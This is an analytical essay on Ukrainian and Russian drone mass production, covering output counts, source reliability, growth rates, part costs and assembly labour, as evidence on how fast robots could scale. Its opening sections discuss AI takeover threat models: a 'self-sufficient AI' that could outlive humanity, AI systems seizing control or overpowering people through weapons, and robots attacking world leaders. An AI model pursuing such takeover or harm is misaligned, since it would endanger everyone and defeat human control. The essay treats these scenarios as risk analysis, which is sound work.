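# Mass drone production in the Russia–Ukraine war as evidence on how fast robots can scale up

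## What is the argument from drones to robots?

Ukraine made 3,000 to 5,000 FPV (first-person view) drones in 2022, the year Russia began its full-scale invasion, and about 3 million in 2025. A pilot flies these small, cheap aircraft through a live video feed and usually loses them in their only attack.

Those estimates come from *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower*, an article in Just Security, a US journal of law and security policy. Counts differ between sources, but they all show production growing. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence think tank, describes an industry that grew from a handful of manufacturers in 2022 to hundreds of companies, which together deliver hundreds of thousands of systems a month. Russia also mass-produces drones. By Just Security's count, it launched more than 54,000 long-range Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in 2025.

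A shortage of shells drove the growth in Ukrainian drone production. In 2022 Russian guns fired 40,000 to 60,000 rounds a day and Ukrainian guns 5,000 to 7,000, according to the Kyiv School of Economics. Precision weapons from partner countries arrived too slowly for a front of some 1,500 kilometres, and Russian countermeasures made them less effective. So soldiers and volunteers fixed munitions to commercial racing drones. *Game of drones* (2025), from the Warsaw research centre OSW, attributes the spread of drones to their low cost and ease of production, and notes that Kyiv saw them as a way to offset Russian artillery. By 2025 drones engaged 80 to 85 per cent of frontline targets. Ukraine's need for a substitute for artillery is an especially clear example of a demand shock, which is a sudden, large and lasting rise in what buyers want and will pay for.

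How fast robots can scale up matters to people who study AI because AI systems depend on people to house, power and repair their computers and to act for them in the physical world. Today's systems are "bottlenecked by their need for human hands", according to *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, and the most dangerous actions need several people to cooperate. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, uses the term self-sufficient AI for AI systems that, together with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, could keep making copies of themselves if every human died. An AI that killed everyone before reaching that stage would also destroy itself.

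Software can be copied at once, but factories have to build robots one at a time, which is one reason to doubt that AI could soon overpower people or replace them at manual work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on runaway growth in which robots and factories build more robots and factories, draws the same contrast. It says that a newly trained AI system can run in millions of copies, while years would pass between the first perfect humanoid robot and the millionth. In the published debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), the journalist Timothy B. Lee allows 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap to run and easy to repair. Ukraine's drones look like evidence that robot production could scale up much faster.

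### The four steps

Put together from the writers who use parts of it, the argument runs like this:

1. Urgent demand multiplied the output of a cheap robot within about three years.
2. Other kinds of robot would respond to urgent demand in the same way.
3. Software would make the robots autonomous as they spread.
4. So the lack of bodies protects people for less time than it seems to.

The first question is how many drones the factories in Ukraine really made, which is a matter of record, at least in principle. The second is how much of the growth came from urgent demand and how much from a worldwide hobby market that already sold the parts. The Kyiv School of Economics notes that in 2022 and 2023 most Ukrainian drones used flight controllers, radio modules and cameras that anyone could order online. The role of these ready-made parts matters a good deal for any robot whose parts nobody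 yet makes in bulk.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) suppose that robots become able to do most manual work, making demand for them close to unlimited. They then look for past cases in which demand for a complex product jumped. Their table includes Ukraine's drones, American fighter planes, tanks and synthetic rubber from the Second World War, Soviet tanks from the same war, and artillery shells made in the US and Europe since 2022. They single out the drones because production began in artisan workshops and passed 2 million a year without traditional factories. They say it is unclear whether such cases are optimistic or pessimistic for robotics.

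The idea that robot production could grow very quickly predates the drone evidence. The introduction to *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an interview by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a world that has solved the control of robots and sees "a rush to build billions of them and cash in". An online essay, *How quickly could robots scale up*, drew on the car companies that switched to making tanks and aircraft in the Second World War, and estimated that converted car factories might make a billion robots a year in under five years. Drones provide a current example, with small firms doing the manufacturing. It is unclear whether humanoid or warehouse robots are similar enough to quadcopters in their parts, factories and buyers for the comparison to hold. Coefficient Giving lists how far progress in military drones spills over to industrial and humanoid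 robots as an open research question. Ground robots used in the war offer one comparison, since they had the same army as a customer, but peacetime buyers have no enemy forcing them to hurry.

Large numbers of drones would not by themselves give AI systems physical reach. A piloted drone extends the reach of its pilot, and 3 million of them need a great many pilots. The argument therefore needs software to replace the pilot, and its supporters can point out that adding a program to a machine costs far less than building the machine. An article in the US Army War College's online journal, War Room (2025), quotes Lyuba Shipovich, who heads the Ukrainian organisation Dignitas, as saying that AI targeting can be added to a drone for as little as 1,000 hryvnia, about $25. That pays for terminal guidance, software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target a human has already chosen.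 In the same article, Viktor Sakharchuk, the head of the drone company Twist Robotics, warns that badly trained do-it-yourself kits flooded the front in 2024 and quickly failed. The Institute for the Study of War's *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet* reports that drones with machine vision still relied on people to tell one target from another in mid-2025.

The conclusion depends on which threat one wants to guard against. An FPV drone can kill a soldier, but it cannot mine quartz or mend a transformer, which Cotra's self-sufficient AI would have to do. But she also thinks it plausible that AI systems could take control of the world while people still did key physical tasks for them, and Coefficient Giving suggests that robots could be catastrophic well before they amounted to an army, for instance if a system could attack particular world leaders. So weapons might give AI the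 means to overpower people well before any machine could replace them. It is an open question whether weapons would close the physical gap sooner than civilian robots would, and how much of it they would close. In their debate, Cotra and Lee also disagree about whether bodies are the main obstacle. She thinks that poor "brains" hold today's humanoids back more than poor bodies do, while he points to clumsy hands, short working lives and the cost of repairs.

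### The machines

The FPV drone is the cheapest of the armed types and by far the most numerous. Just Security puts its price at $300 to $400, and Defence Blog's *What Ukraine’s drones really cost* estimates about $400. Its pilot can circle a tank, look for the weakest point and fly the drone into it. The Kyiv School of Economics reports that Ukrainian crews hit 30,000 to 45,000 targets a month this way and can reach anything within about 10 kilometres of the front. The main threat to these drones is jamming, radio interference that cuts the link between pilot and drone or blocks satellite navigation. One answer is the fibre-optic drone, which receives its commands through a thin cable that it trails as it flies.

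Reconnaissance drones find targets and correct artillery fire. The most common is the Mavic, a camera drone from the Chinese company DJI. Small multicopters like it stay up for 30 to 50 minutes, while fixed-wing models fly for two or three hours and work 30 to 50 kilometres out. They carry costly cameras and radios. The Kyiv School of Economics estimates that the drones Ukraine shoots down near the front are worth about ten times what it spends on shooting them down. Ukraine's cheapest interceptors cost $800, so a typical Russian reconnaissance aircraft would be worth $8,000 or more.

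A multicopter bomber is reusable. It flies mostly at night, carries up to 15 kilograms, and hovers over a shelter or a building to drop several munitions one after another, with the operator correcting the aim between drops. Crews also use bombers to lay mines and to carry food, water and medicine to positions that trucks can't reach. One Ukrainian regiment made 1,603 such deliveries in 2024. Because a bomber flies many missions, its purchase price is a poorer guide to the cost of using it than an FPV drone's is. A bomber's price is somewhere in the $400 to $400,000 range that Just Security gives for Ukrainian drones as a whole.

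Long-range strike drones are larger one-way aircraft that fly hundreds of kilometres or more to a fixed target such as a refinery, an arms depot or an airfield. The Ukrainian company Fire Point charges about $50,000 for its FP-1, according to Militarnyi's *Fire Point Announces Production of 200 Drones per Day*. Price estimates for the Russian equivalent, the Geran, which derives from the Iranian Shahed, differ by a factor of four. Just Security says up to $50,000, and the Kyiv School of Economics says up to $200,000. Militarnyi says the FP-1 costs about a third as much as a Shahed, which implies about $150,000. Even the highest estimate is far below the price of a US-made Patriot missile, which can shoot one down and costs more than $3 million, though the spread leaves it unclear how cheap these drones are.

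That gap in price explains the use of interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in the air. The simplest start at $800 and target reconnaissance aircraft. The Sting, which the Ukrainian company Wild Hornets designed to bring down Shaheds, costs about $2,500. Interceptors must fly faster than 300 kilometres an hour to bring down Shaheds.

Ground robots run on wheels or tracks. They haul ammunition and water, bring back the wounded, and lay and clear mines. Some carry a machine gun or a grenade launcher. Their prices vary because there are so many models; Ukrainian teams had developed more than 280 by early 2025. One brigade uses them to move several dozen tonnes of cargo a week.

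A drone flown by a human pilot only just counts as a robot under the usual definition. *Robotics* (2021), the vocabulary standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a robot as a programmed mechanism with "a degree of autonomy" that performs locomotion, manipulation or positioning, and the draft revision keeps this wording. An FPV drone has a degree of autonomy because a small onboard computer, the flight controller, adjusts the speed of each of the four motors many times a second to hold the tilt and turn the pilot asks for. That autonomy only covers staying in the air. The drone also qualifies through locomotion alone, since it moves through open space and grips nothing, whereas most of the manual work that people do consists of handling things.

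### Counting a build-up

Figures for drone "production" can refer to capacity, output or deliveries. Capacity is what factories could make if they had enough orders, parts and staff to run fully. Output is what they made, and deliveries are what the armed forces received. The Kyiv School of Economics writes that Ukraine can produce up to 10 million drones a year, which is capacity for all kinds of drone, while the 3 million at the start of this section is output of FPV drones only.

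Two measures describe speed. The annual multiplier is one year's production divided by the previous year's. The doubling time is how long production takes to double at that rate, and in months it equals 12 × log 2 ÷ log *m*, where *m* is the annual multiplier. A multiplier of 2 means a doubling time of 12 months. Suppose an invented country reports these figures:

| Drones | Year one | Year two |
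|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 1,000,000 | 2,400,000 |
| Output | 600,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Deliveries | 500,000 | 1,200,000 |

Output grew by a factor of 2.5, a doubling time of about nine months. But a newspaper that compared the army's 500,000 in year one with the industry's 2.4 million in year two would calculate a growth factor of 4.8 and a doubling time of just over five months. Real reports on drones often give a figure without making clear which of the three it is.

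FPV drone production grew from 3,000–5,000 in 2022 to 3 million in 2025, multiplying by an average of 8 to 10 each year, or doubling roughly every four months. Much of that speed comes from having started near zero. Denain and Rivière make the same point about humanoid robots, whose output now doubles every six months. They say that going from a few hundred machines to a few thousand is far easier than going from 500,000 to a million.

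## How many drones have been built, and how reliable are the counts?

Ukraine made about 4 million drones in 2025, roughly three quarters of them FPV drones. That is the most reliable annual total for either side. Claims for Ukraine's 2026 output run from 5 million to 10 million, and estimates of Russia's 2025 output differ by a factor of two or three. Outsiders can't audit these figures because Ukraine classifies most of its arms purchases and Russia publishes no detailed data on military production. In 2024 the Ukrainian state signed drone contracts worth 114 billion hryvnias, and OSW reports that only 15.4 billion of that went through Prozorro, the open tender system.

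### Ukraine's figures

The usual figure of 3,000 to 5,000 FPV drones built in 2022 can only be an estimate, because volunteers and soldiers put many of them together in home workshops. *Ukrajinská ekonomika prošla výraznou „dronizací“*, an article in the Czech business daily Hospodářské noviny, gives about 300,000 for 2023, 1.7 million for 2024 and 3 million for 2025. Its figures for 2022 and 2025 match those in Just Security, and both publications also compare drone output per person in Ukraine and Russia, so they probably share a source and should count as one piece of evidence.

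The often-quoted total of 800,000 drones of all kinds for 2023 has no clear origin. It would mean that Ukraine made about 500,000 drones of other types that year besides its 300,000 FPV drones. Subtracting FPV drones from OSW's 2024 total of 2.2 million also leaves 500,000. It seems unlikely that production of other types stayed flat while FPV production grew almost sixfold, so the 800,000 figure should carry a wide margin of error.

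Deliveries to the Ukrainian state in 2024 were lower than OSW's total. By 29 October suppliers had delivered 1.28 million drones, with another 367,000 due by the end of the year, according to LB.ua's *Міноборони* (2024). The interior ministry, the police, the National Guard, the security service, army units and volunteer groups also bought drones separately, which could account for the gap of roughly half a million. But the deliveries also included drones that Ukraine did not make, such as DJI Mavic-type reconnaissance copters. OSW counts nearly 600,000 light drones imported from China in 2024. Nobody has published enough data to correct the delivery figure for either the separate purchases or the imported drones.

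The main source for 2025 is Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, who said on 24 December that the armed forces would receive 3 million FPV drones by the end of the year, nearly 2.5 times as many as in 2024 (Zadorozhnyy, 2025, *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones*). The Defence Procurement Agency, the ministry's purchasing arm, supplied 2.4 million of them, and another 200,000 came through an online marketplace where units choose their own drones. Other buyers presumably supplied the remaining 400,000.

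Shmyhal's ratio implies that about 1.2 million FPV drones were delivered in 2024, while Hospodářské noviny puts output that year at 1.7 million. For 2025, both give 3 million, although Shmyhal is counting deliveries and the newspaper is counting output, so someone may have relabelled a delivery figure as production. FPV numbers grew by a factor of 2.5 or 1.8 in 2025, depending on which 2024 figure one uses.

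Earlier announcements by the agency make Shmyhal's number believable. The agency had delivered 420,000 drones by mid-April 2025, according to LB.ua's *Агенція оборонних закупівель* (2025). By the end of July it had delivered more than a million FPV drones and had over 2 million under contract for the year, according to Hubina's *Ukraine hits milestone with 1 million FPV drones delivered to its military* (2025). To reach 2.4 million by late December, it had to deliver about 290,000 a month from August, double its earlier pace, but most of the orders were already in place.

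Sources agree more closely on the total for all drone types. Ukraine's defence ministry said in April 2026 that the country had produced more than 4 million drones in 2025 and was aiming for over 7 million in 2026 (Wall, 2026, *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units*). TechRadar's *Ukraine says allied billions could unleash the largest drone production* (2026) attributes a similar 2025 figure, roughly 4 million including naval drones, to independent analysts. The article doesn't name the analysts, so their estimate may be based on the ministry's number. They expect 5 to 6 million for 2026, below the ministry's target.

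In July 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky gave a much higher figure, saying that Ukraine now produces 10 million drones a year and could reach 20 million with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Plans to Double Drone Production to 20M Per Year*). The Kyiv School of Economics also gives 10 million, but as the number Ukraine could produce, so Zelensky was probably quoting capacity rather than output.

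The estimate of 8 to 9 million FPV drones for 2026 is weaker still. It comes from an interview with Yehor Firsov, a serviceman and former member of parliament. The headline of RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026) describes the drones as already produced, but the article's summary uses the future tense. According to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026), Firsov was recalling remarks that Zelensky made in 2023. His range is also close to the annual capacity of more than 8 million FPV drones that the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine announced in January in *Ukrainian Defense Industry* (2026), so this too may be a capacity figure reported as output.

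| Period | Figure | What it counts | Kind of count | Who says it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,000–5,000 | FPV drones | Output, estimated | Just Security, Hospodářské noviny |
| 2023 | About 300,000 | FPV drones | Output, estimated | Hospodářské noviny |
| 2023 | 800,000 | All drones | Output | Origin unclear |
| 2024 | 1.7 million | FPV drones | Output, estimated | Hospodářské noviny |
| 2024 | About 1.2 million | FPV drones | Deliveries | Implied by Shmyhal's ratio, in Zadorozhnyy |
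| 2024, to 29 October | 1.28 million | All types, some imported | Deliveries | Defence ministry, in LB.ua |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | All drones | Output, estimated | OSW |
| 2025 | 3 million | FPV drones | Deliveries | Shmyhal, in Zadorozhnyy |
| 2025 | Over 4 million | All drones | Output | Defence ministry, in Wall |
| January 2026 | Over 8 million a year | FPV drones | Capacity | National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine |
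| 2026 | Over 7 million | All drones | Planned output | Defence ministry, in Wall |
| 2026 | 5–6 million | Flying and naval drones | Forecast output | Unnamed analysts, in TechRadar |
| July 2026 | 10 million a year | All drones | Presented as output, probably capacity | Zelensky, in Struck-Feshchenko |
| November 2026 | 8–9 million | FPV drones | Forecast output | Firsov, in UA.News |

Ukrainian officials tend to quote large production capacities when they want allies to pay for more drones. In March 2024 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, said Ukraine could make 2 million drones a year with extra money from the US and other Western countries, according to Espreso's *Уряд законтрактував 1,6 млн дронів із початку року* (2024). In 2026 a deputy defence minister told NATO lawmakers that Ukraine could make 20 million a year if allies commit enough. Such claims have some credibility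 because Ukraine has kept an earlier promise. In December 2023 Zelensky promised a million drones for the following year, and the state alone had received more than that by October 2024. But factories may lack the money to use their full capacity, and officials seeking funds have an incentive to blur capacity with output. Deliveries are a safer count because, although ministers also benefit from large delivery numbers, the state paid for those drones and has the contracts.

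Combat records offer a rough check. Ukraine's defence ministry says it verified about 105,800 drone strikes in January 2026 and 257,264 in October, according to UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck* (2026). The ten-month total was 1.9 million. OSW estimates that 60 to 80 per cent of FPV drone strikes fail to destroy their targets, which would mean 2.5 to 5 drones for each success, or 4.8 to 9.5 million drones used in ten months. That range is too wide to show whether the analysts or Firsov is right, and it may be too high, since one reusable bomber can score many hits and the ministry may also count hits that only damage a target. Still, it suggests that output really is several million a year. The strike counts should also be treated with caution because the ministry now uses combat data to rank drones for purchase, so manufacturers gain when crews record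 more hits with their models.

### The 370 per cent headline

On 11 October 2026 the defence ministry said its procurement agency had contracted for 300 per cent more drones so far that year than in 2025, according to a statement quoted in Interfax-Ukraine's *Міноборони* (2026). Over "recent months" the agency had contracted for about 5.5 times as many drones as in the same months of 2025. Its FPV contracts already exceeded the total for 2025 by 54 per cent, and deliveries had grown almost 3.7 times.

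*Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Kyiv Independent, 2026) misreports the ministry's figure. The ministry said that one agency's deliveries had grown to 3.7 times their old level, which is an increase of 270 per cent. An agency with more money can buy a larger share of what the factories already make, so its deliveries can grow much faster than production. The ministry mentioned deliveries in a sentence about FPV drones, so the 3.7 probably doesn't cover other types.

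The ministry gave no absolute numbers, and its English-language version, which UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%* (2026) carries, has none either. They can be roughly reconstructed from the 2025 figures. If the agency's FPV contracts in 2025 came to about the 2.4 million it delivered, then 54 per cent more is 3.7 million by October 2026. For deliveries, everything depends on the period the ministry had in mind:

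- January to July 2025, when the agency delivered just over a million FPV drones, gives about 3.7 million.
- January to early October 2025, when it had delivered perhaps 1.7 million, gives about 6.3 million.
- The whole of 2025 gives 8.9 million.

Only the lowest of these is easily consistent with the contracts, though some of the drones delivered in 2026 must have come from orders signed in 2025.

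Two of the ministry's percentages are also hard to reconcile. If contracts for all drones were four times those of 2025 while FPV contracts were only 1.54 times, the agency must have ordered nearly two and a half times as many non-FPV drones in 2026 as drones of all kinds in 2025. That would be odd, because FPV drones were the agency's largest category in the first half of 2026, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026). Perhaps the 300 per cent refers to money or to a shorter period.

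According to the same ministry page, the agency's drone contracts in the first half of 2026 were worth 333.6 billion hryvnias, twice the amount a year earlier. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Doubles Multicopter Drone Procurement in Early 2026* (2026) reports that Fedorov, as defence minister, said in March that the number of drones going to the front had doubled from the same period of 2025. Contract values and unit numbers therefore both support a doubling. Any growth beyond that would have had to come in the summer and autumn, which is possible, since the ministry credited money from international partners for the increase.

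### Russia's FPV drones

Russian officials have given figures that roughly agree. In July 2024 the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, told troops that Russia was making nearly 4,000 FPV drones a day, as Savage (2024) reports in *Ukraine conflict*. That is almost 1.5 million a year. President Vladimir Putin later put the 2024 output of all drones at 1.4 million, according to News Times' *Russian aircraft production surges as Putin pivots to drone war* (2026). In a June 2026 interview with Kommersant, relayed by the state news agency TASS, the first deputy prime minister, Denis Manturov, said Russian companies could supply over 15,000 FPV drones a day, a number that had taken them a month to make in 2023. If he is right, Russia went from making about 180,000 a year in 2023 to a capacity of 5.5 million a year by mid-2026.

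Ukraine's military gives higher numbers for Russia. The Ukrainian General Staff said in April 2026 that Russia planned to make more than 7 million FPV drones that year, 3 million more than in 2025 (RBC-Ukraine, *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year*, 2026). That implies about 4 million in 2025, a million more than Ukraine's own forces received. In May the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, put the plan at 7.3 million FPV drones and 7.8 million warheads (Kyiv Post, 2026). Russian drone production in April 2026 was 117 per cent higher than a year before, according to Ukrainian News, relaying Bloomberg (*Russia sharply increases drone production*, 2026). Growth at that rate from 4 million would exceed the planned 7 million, but it doesn't confirm the 4 million figure.

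Some estimates of Russian production are much lower. Just Security says that Ukraine makes 6 to 9 times as many drones per person of working age as Russia. If Russia has about four times as many people of working age, 3 million Ukrainian FPV drones would correspond to between 1.3 and 2 million Russian ones. Another estimate, whose origin is unclear, puts Russia's total at 1.2 to 1.8 million drones.

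These numbers can't all describe the same thing. An estimate near the bottom of that range would mean that Russian output in 2025 was no higher than the 1.4 million Putin claimed for 2024, which is hard to believe unless he exaggerated a good deal. The General Staff's 4 million is hard to reconcile with its claim, in the same statement, that Ukraine was using 1.3 strike drones for every Russian one. If Ukraine used the 3 million FPV drones it received in 2025, that ratio would put Russian use at about 2.3 million. Russia could have stockpiled the rest, or Ukraine could have gained its advantage only in early 2026, when its deliveries doubled. Russian output in 2025 seems most likely to have been between 2 and 4 million, but the evidence is thin. The 7 million for 2026 is a plan reported by Ukrainian officers.

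Almost everyone who publishes a figure for Russian drone production has a stake in it. Belousov was addressing soldiers who wanted to hear that drones were coming. Ukraine's General Staff has reason to stress the threat because it depends on allies, and it thanked Germany and Sweden for help with electronic warfare in the same statement as its figure. A low Russian total helps Just Security's argument that other countries should learn from Ukraine's model of many competing private firms.

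Estimates from foreign officials are not always independent. In November 2026 the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, said that Russia could use around 10 million drones that year and 20 million in 2027, but he was citing Ukrainian forecasts. Valeriy Romanenko, a Ukrainian aviation expert, called the 20 million "absolutely unrealistic", according to Fakti.bg's *Expert forecasts how many Russian attack drones will target Ukraine in 2027*. He also said that nobody can count FPV drones well, because factories ship the components in compact form to scattered warehouses and branches, where workers add the propellers and the warhead. Counts of kits, finished aircraft and drones that reach the front would therefore differ.

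### Long-range drones

The counts are more reliable for Russia's long-range strike drones, because Ukraine can count them as they arrive. Russia launched 5,131 Shahed-type drones in December 2025, or about 166 a day. Of these, 3,065 were strike drones and the rest were decoys meant to draw fire (Anokhin 2026, *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, Institute for Science and International Security). If the same share held for the 54,000 launches in 2025, Russia fired about 32,000 strike drones that year.

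That is close to outside analysts' production estimates. They put Russia's capacity at about 30,000 Shahed-type attack drones a year in September 2025, according to a New York Times report relayed in *Russia can produce 30,000 Shaheds year and may double output, NYT reports* (Vialko, 2025). A year later, Politico's figure was more than 36,000, according to Главком's *Росія запланувала виробляти сотні тисяч дронів щороку* (2026). PRM.ua's *Information about Russia's plans to increase production of attack drones* puts the maximum for the two main Geran models at 45,000 to 50,000 a year. It also cites Ukraine's military intelligence as saying that Russia makes up to 170 drones a day, including decoys, which is almost exactly the December launch rate.

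Syrskyi's figures are far higher. Free Malaysia Today's *Ukraine’s top commander says Russia plans big boost in drone production* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he said Russia was making 404 "Shaheds" of different types a day and aimed for 1,000. Ukrinform's *Syrskyi* reports a similar figure from him, more than 400 long-range drones a day, in remarks that credited military intelligence for information on Russia's plans. At 404 a day, Russia would make about 147,000 a year. In May the intelligence service itself put Russia's plan for 2026 at 110,000 long-range drones, including about 60,000 strike drones, according to Litnarovych's *Russia Could Soon Produce 500 Shahed and Jet Drones Daily* (2026). The 110,000 total averages about 300 a day. In October the service said that Russia's order for the year topped 100,000, according to Katola's *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires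 them* (2026).

| Source | Figure | Daily rate | Kind of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vialko | 30,000 a year | 82 | Capacity, strike drones, 2025 |
| Главком | Over 36,000 a year | 99 or more | Capacity, strike drones, 2026 |
| Anokhin | 5,131 in a month | 166 | Launches with decoys, December 2025 |
| PRM.ua | 170 a day | 170 | Output with decoys |
| Litnarovych | 110,000 a year | 301 | Plan, all long-range types, 2026 |
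| Free Malaysia Today | 404 a day | 404 | Output as claimed by Syrskyi, January 2026 |

Decoys and reconnaissance models explain part of the spread in the estimates. They can't easily explain Syrskyi's number, since Russia was launching well under half as many drones a month earlier and would have had to store the rest. The launch counts and outside capacity estimates support each other and point to growth from a base of 30,000 to 40,000 strike drones a year.

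Ukraine says less about its own long-range drones. In December 2024 its defence minister reported contracts for almost 30,000 of them, according to УНН's *Количество экипажей БПЛА в армии за год выросло в 7 раз* (2024). Ukraine used six times as many in 2025 as in 2024, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), which gives neither total. The council, which wants foreign investment, states capacity as $25 billion a year, and that doesn't show how many aircraft Ukraine can build. It would pay for 500,000 drones at the $50,000 that Fire Point charges for an FP-1, but only 62,500 at $400,000, the top of Just Security's price range. Fire Point alone has announced 200 drones a day, or 73,000 a year, which is already above the lower figure.

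### How fast did output grow?

Drone output grew fivefold, from 800,000 in 2023 to 4 million in 2025, which means it doubled about every 10 months. FPV output doubled nine or ten times between 2022 and 2025, or about once every four months on average, but its growth was very uneven over those three years.

| Drones and years | Multiplier | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| FPV output, 2022 to 2023 | 60–100 | About 2 months |
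| FPV output, 2023 to 2024 | 5.7 | 5 months |
| FPV output, 2024 to 2025 | 1.8 | 15 months |
| FPV deliveries, 2024 to 2025 | 2.5 | 9 months |
| All drones, 2025 to 2026, if Ukraine meets its plan of 7 million | 1.75 | 15 months |

About two thirds of the doublings happened in the first year, when Ukraine's production of FPV drones rose from a few thousand to 300,000, a tenth of what it made in 2025. Production then rose by about 1.4 million in 2024 and another 1.3 million in 2025, which is closer to linear growth than exponential.

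The starting figure, for 2022, is the least certain. If volunteers and soldiers actually made 50,000 FPV drones that year, the doubling time to reach 3 million in 2025 would be 6 months instead of less than 4. Starting the count in 2023 gives a doubling time of 7 months. Neither change affects how many drones the army received.

Sources disagree about whether growth slowed in 2026. If Firsov is right, FPV output nearly tripled, doubling about every 8 months. TechRadar's analysts estimate that output of all drones grew by 25 to 50 per cent, a rate at which doubling would take at least 20 months.

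### Drones and money

The value of sales grew far more slowly than the number of drones. OSW puts the sector's sold industrial output at 14.1 billion hryvnias in 2022, 23.6 billion in 2023 and 42.9 billion in 2024. That is a threefold rise in two years, or a doubling every 15 months, and part of the rise is inflation. The number of FPV drones produced rose several hundredfold over the same period.

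Most of this gap comes from the low price of FPV drones. At $400 each, the 4,000 or so that Ukraine made in 2022 were worth $1.6 million, well under one per cent of the sector's sales. FPV production therefore could not noticeably raise total sales until it reached the hundreds of thousands. In 2024, 1.7 million FPV drones at $300 to $400 each were worth 21 to 28 billion hryvnias at the exchange rate OSW uses, which is most of the 28.8 billion by which sales had grown since 2022.

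But that leaves no room for long-range drones, which cost far more. By December 2024 the defence ministry had spent more than 87 billion hryvnias on drones that year, including 59 billion on long-range models, according to УНН. The long-range spending alone exceeds the 42.9 billion OSW gives for the sold output of the entire sector. Some of the money may have been advance payment for drones delivered in 2025. OSW's series probably also misses part of the industry. It appears to follow the official class for aircraft and spacecraft, which includes ordinary aeroplanes and helicopters and could leave out workshops and electronics firms registered under other classes. Including ordinary aircraft would raise the 2022 base and missing firms would lower the 2024 figure, so both would make growth look slower than it was.

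Cheaper drones might also explain some of the gap, but the evidence for falling prices is weak. Excluding long-range models, the ministry's 2024 budget was 28 billion hryvnias for roughly 1.3 to 1.6 million drones, or about $400 to $500 each. That average is consistent with today's FPV prices if the total included some Mavics and bombers. In 2026 the ministry had to let the value of fibre-optic drone contracts change because the world price of optical fibre was rising fast.

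OSW also gives the sector's total revenue, which is larger than sold output and rose from 44 billion hryvnias in 2023 to as much as 100 billion in 2024. This total may count some drones and parts twice when one firm sells to another. Even so, revenue grew about 2.3 times while the number of drones grew 2.75 times, if the 2023 figure of 800,000 is right. These growth rates imply doubling times of 10 months for revenue and 8 months for drones.

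## Why could cheap drones be built so quickly?

When Russia invaded, factories, mostly in China, were already making every part of an FPV drone in bulk for hobbyists and farmers. Ukrainian firms bought the parts and assembled them, which takes a few hours of work per drone and little machinery. In about 2023 they began making some of the parts too, but they still import most of the materials and chips for those parts.

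The hobby also suited mass assembly because enthusiasts usually buy motors, frames, video systems and transmitters separately and build the drone themselves, according to Digital Camera World's *Kamikaze drones in the Ukraine conflict are causing an FPV component shortage*. Parts from different makers therefore already worked together, so a new firm could choose from what was already on sale instead of designing a drone from scratch.

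### The parts and their prices

A carbon-fibre frame holds the drone together. Four electric motors turn the propellers, and a speed controller sets how much current each motor gets. The pilot's commands reach the flight controller through a radio receiver. A camera and a video transmitter send the picture back, and a lithium battery powers all of it.

Several of these parts depend on industries much bigger than the drone hobby. The motors need neodymium magnets, which makers of electric cars and wind turbines also buy. Samsung and other large battery makers sell the lithium cells. The main chip in a flight controller often comes from a family that the European company STMicroelectronics sells for many civilian products, according to *Drones* (Tollast, 2025), a study for the Royal United Services Institute in London. Larger bomber drones use motors and speed controllers from crop-spraying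 aircraft.

The prices in the table are rough. The frame, motor and propeller prices come from AviationNews.eu's *Inside the Making of a Modern FPV Drone* (2025), the price of the two controllers comes from Tollast, and the battery price comes from the Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal*. The shares are based on an assumed cost of $400 per drone.

| Part | Price | Share of a $400 drone |
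|---|---|---|
| Frame | $20–50 | 5–13% |
| Four motors | About $60 | 15% |
| Propellers | $3–5 | 1% |
| Flight controller and speed controller | About $70 | 18% |
| Battery | $90–130 | 23–33% |
| What is left for camera, video transmitter, radio receiver, labour and profit | $85–157 | 21–39% |

No single part makes up most of the cost. The shares are approximate, partly because the AviationNews.eu figures are for a drone with 5-inch propellers, which is smaller than many the armies fly. The cheapest combination in the table costs $243 before the camera, the radio or any labour. Yet the Ukrainian firm Escadrone had cut the cost of its basic 7-inch model to $284 by January 2024, according to Euromaidan Press (2024). Either large buyers pay much less than the prices in the table, or some quoted costs leave out the battery. Tollast warns that costs below $500 often exclude labour, the ground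 station, the pilot's goggles and the explosive.

### A few hours of work

Engineers at the drone maker Escadrone were 21 or 22 years old on average, and only one had an engineering degree. Its founder told Euromaidan Press that the business didn't need a big plant. Drone makers also didn't need the presses, moulds and paint shops of a car factory, because suppliers had already done the difficult manufacturing.

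The workshops have since become factories. In ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones*, an interview from early 2026, Catarina Buchatskiy of the Snake Island Institute describes multi-storey warehouses of hundreds of thousands of square feet, many of them underground, where hundreds of employees assemble thousands of drones a month. One factory makes 10,000 a month. Buchatskiy doesn't give that factory's headcount, but if it employs 200 to 500 people who each work about 165 hours a month, a drone takes roughly three to eight hours of labour, including that of storekeepers and managers.

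At that rate, Ukraine's 2025 output of 3 million FPV drones would need 25 such factories and 5,000 to 12,500 workers. Even if the true number is several times higher, a country at war can find that many people. The estimate excludes work that soldiers do later. Buchatskiy says units near the front often rebuild new drones for the mission, and almost always replace the video transmitter, because the factory can't predict which frequencies will be free of jamming.

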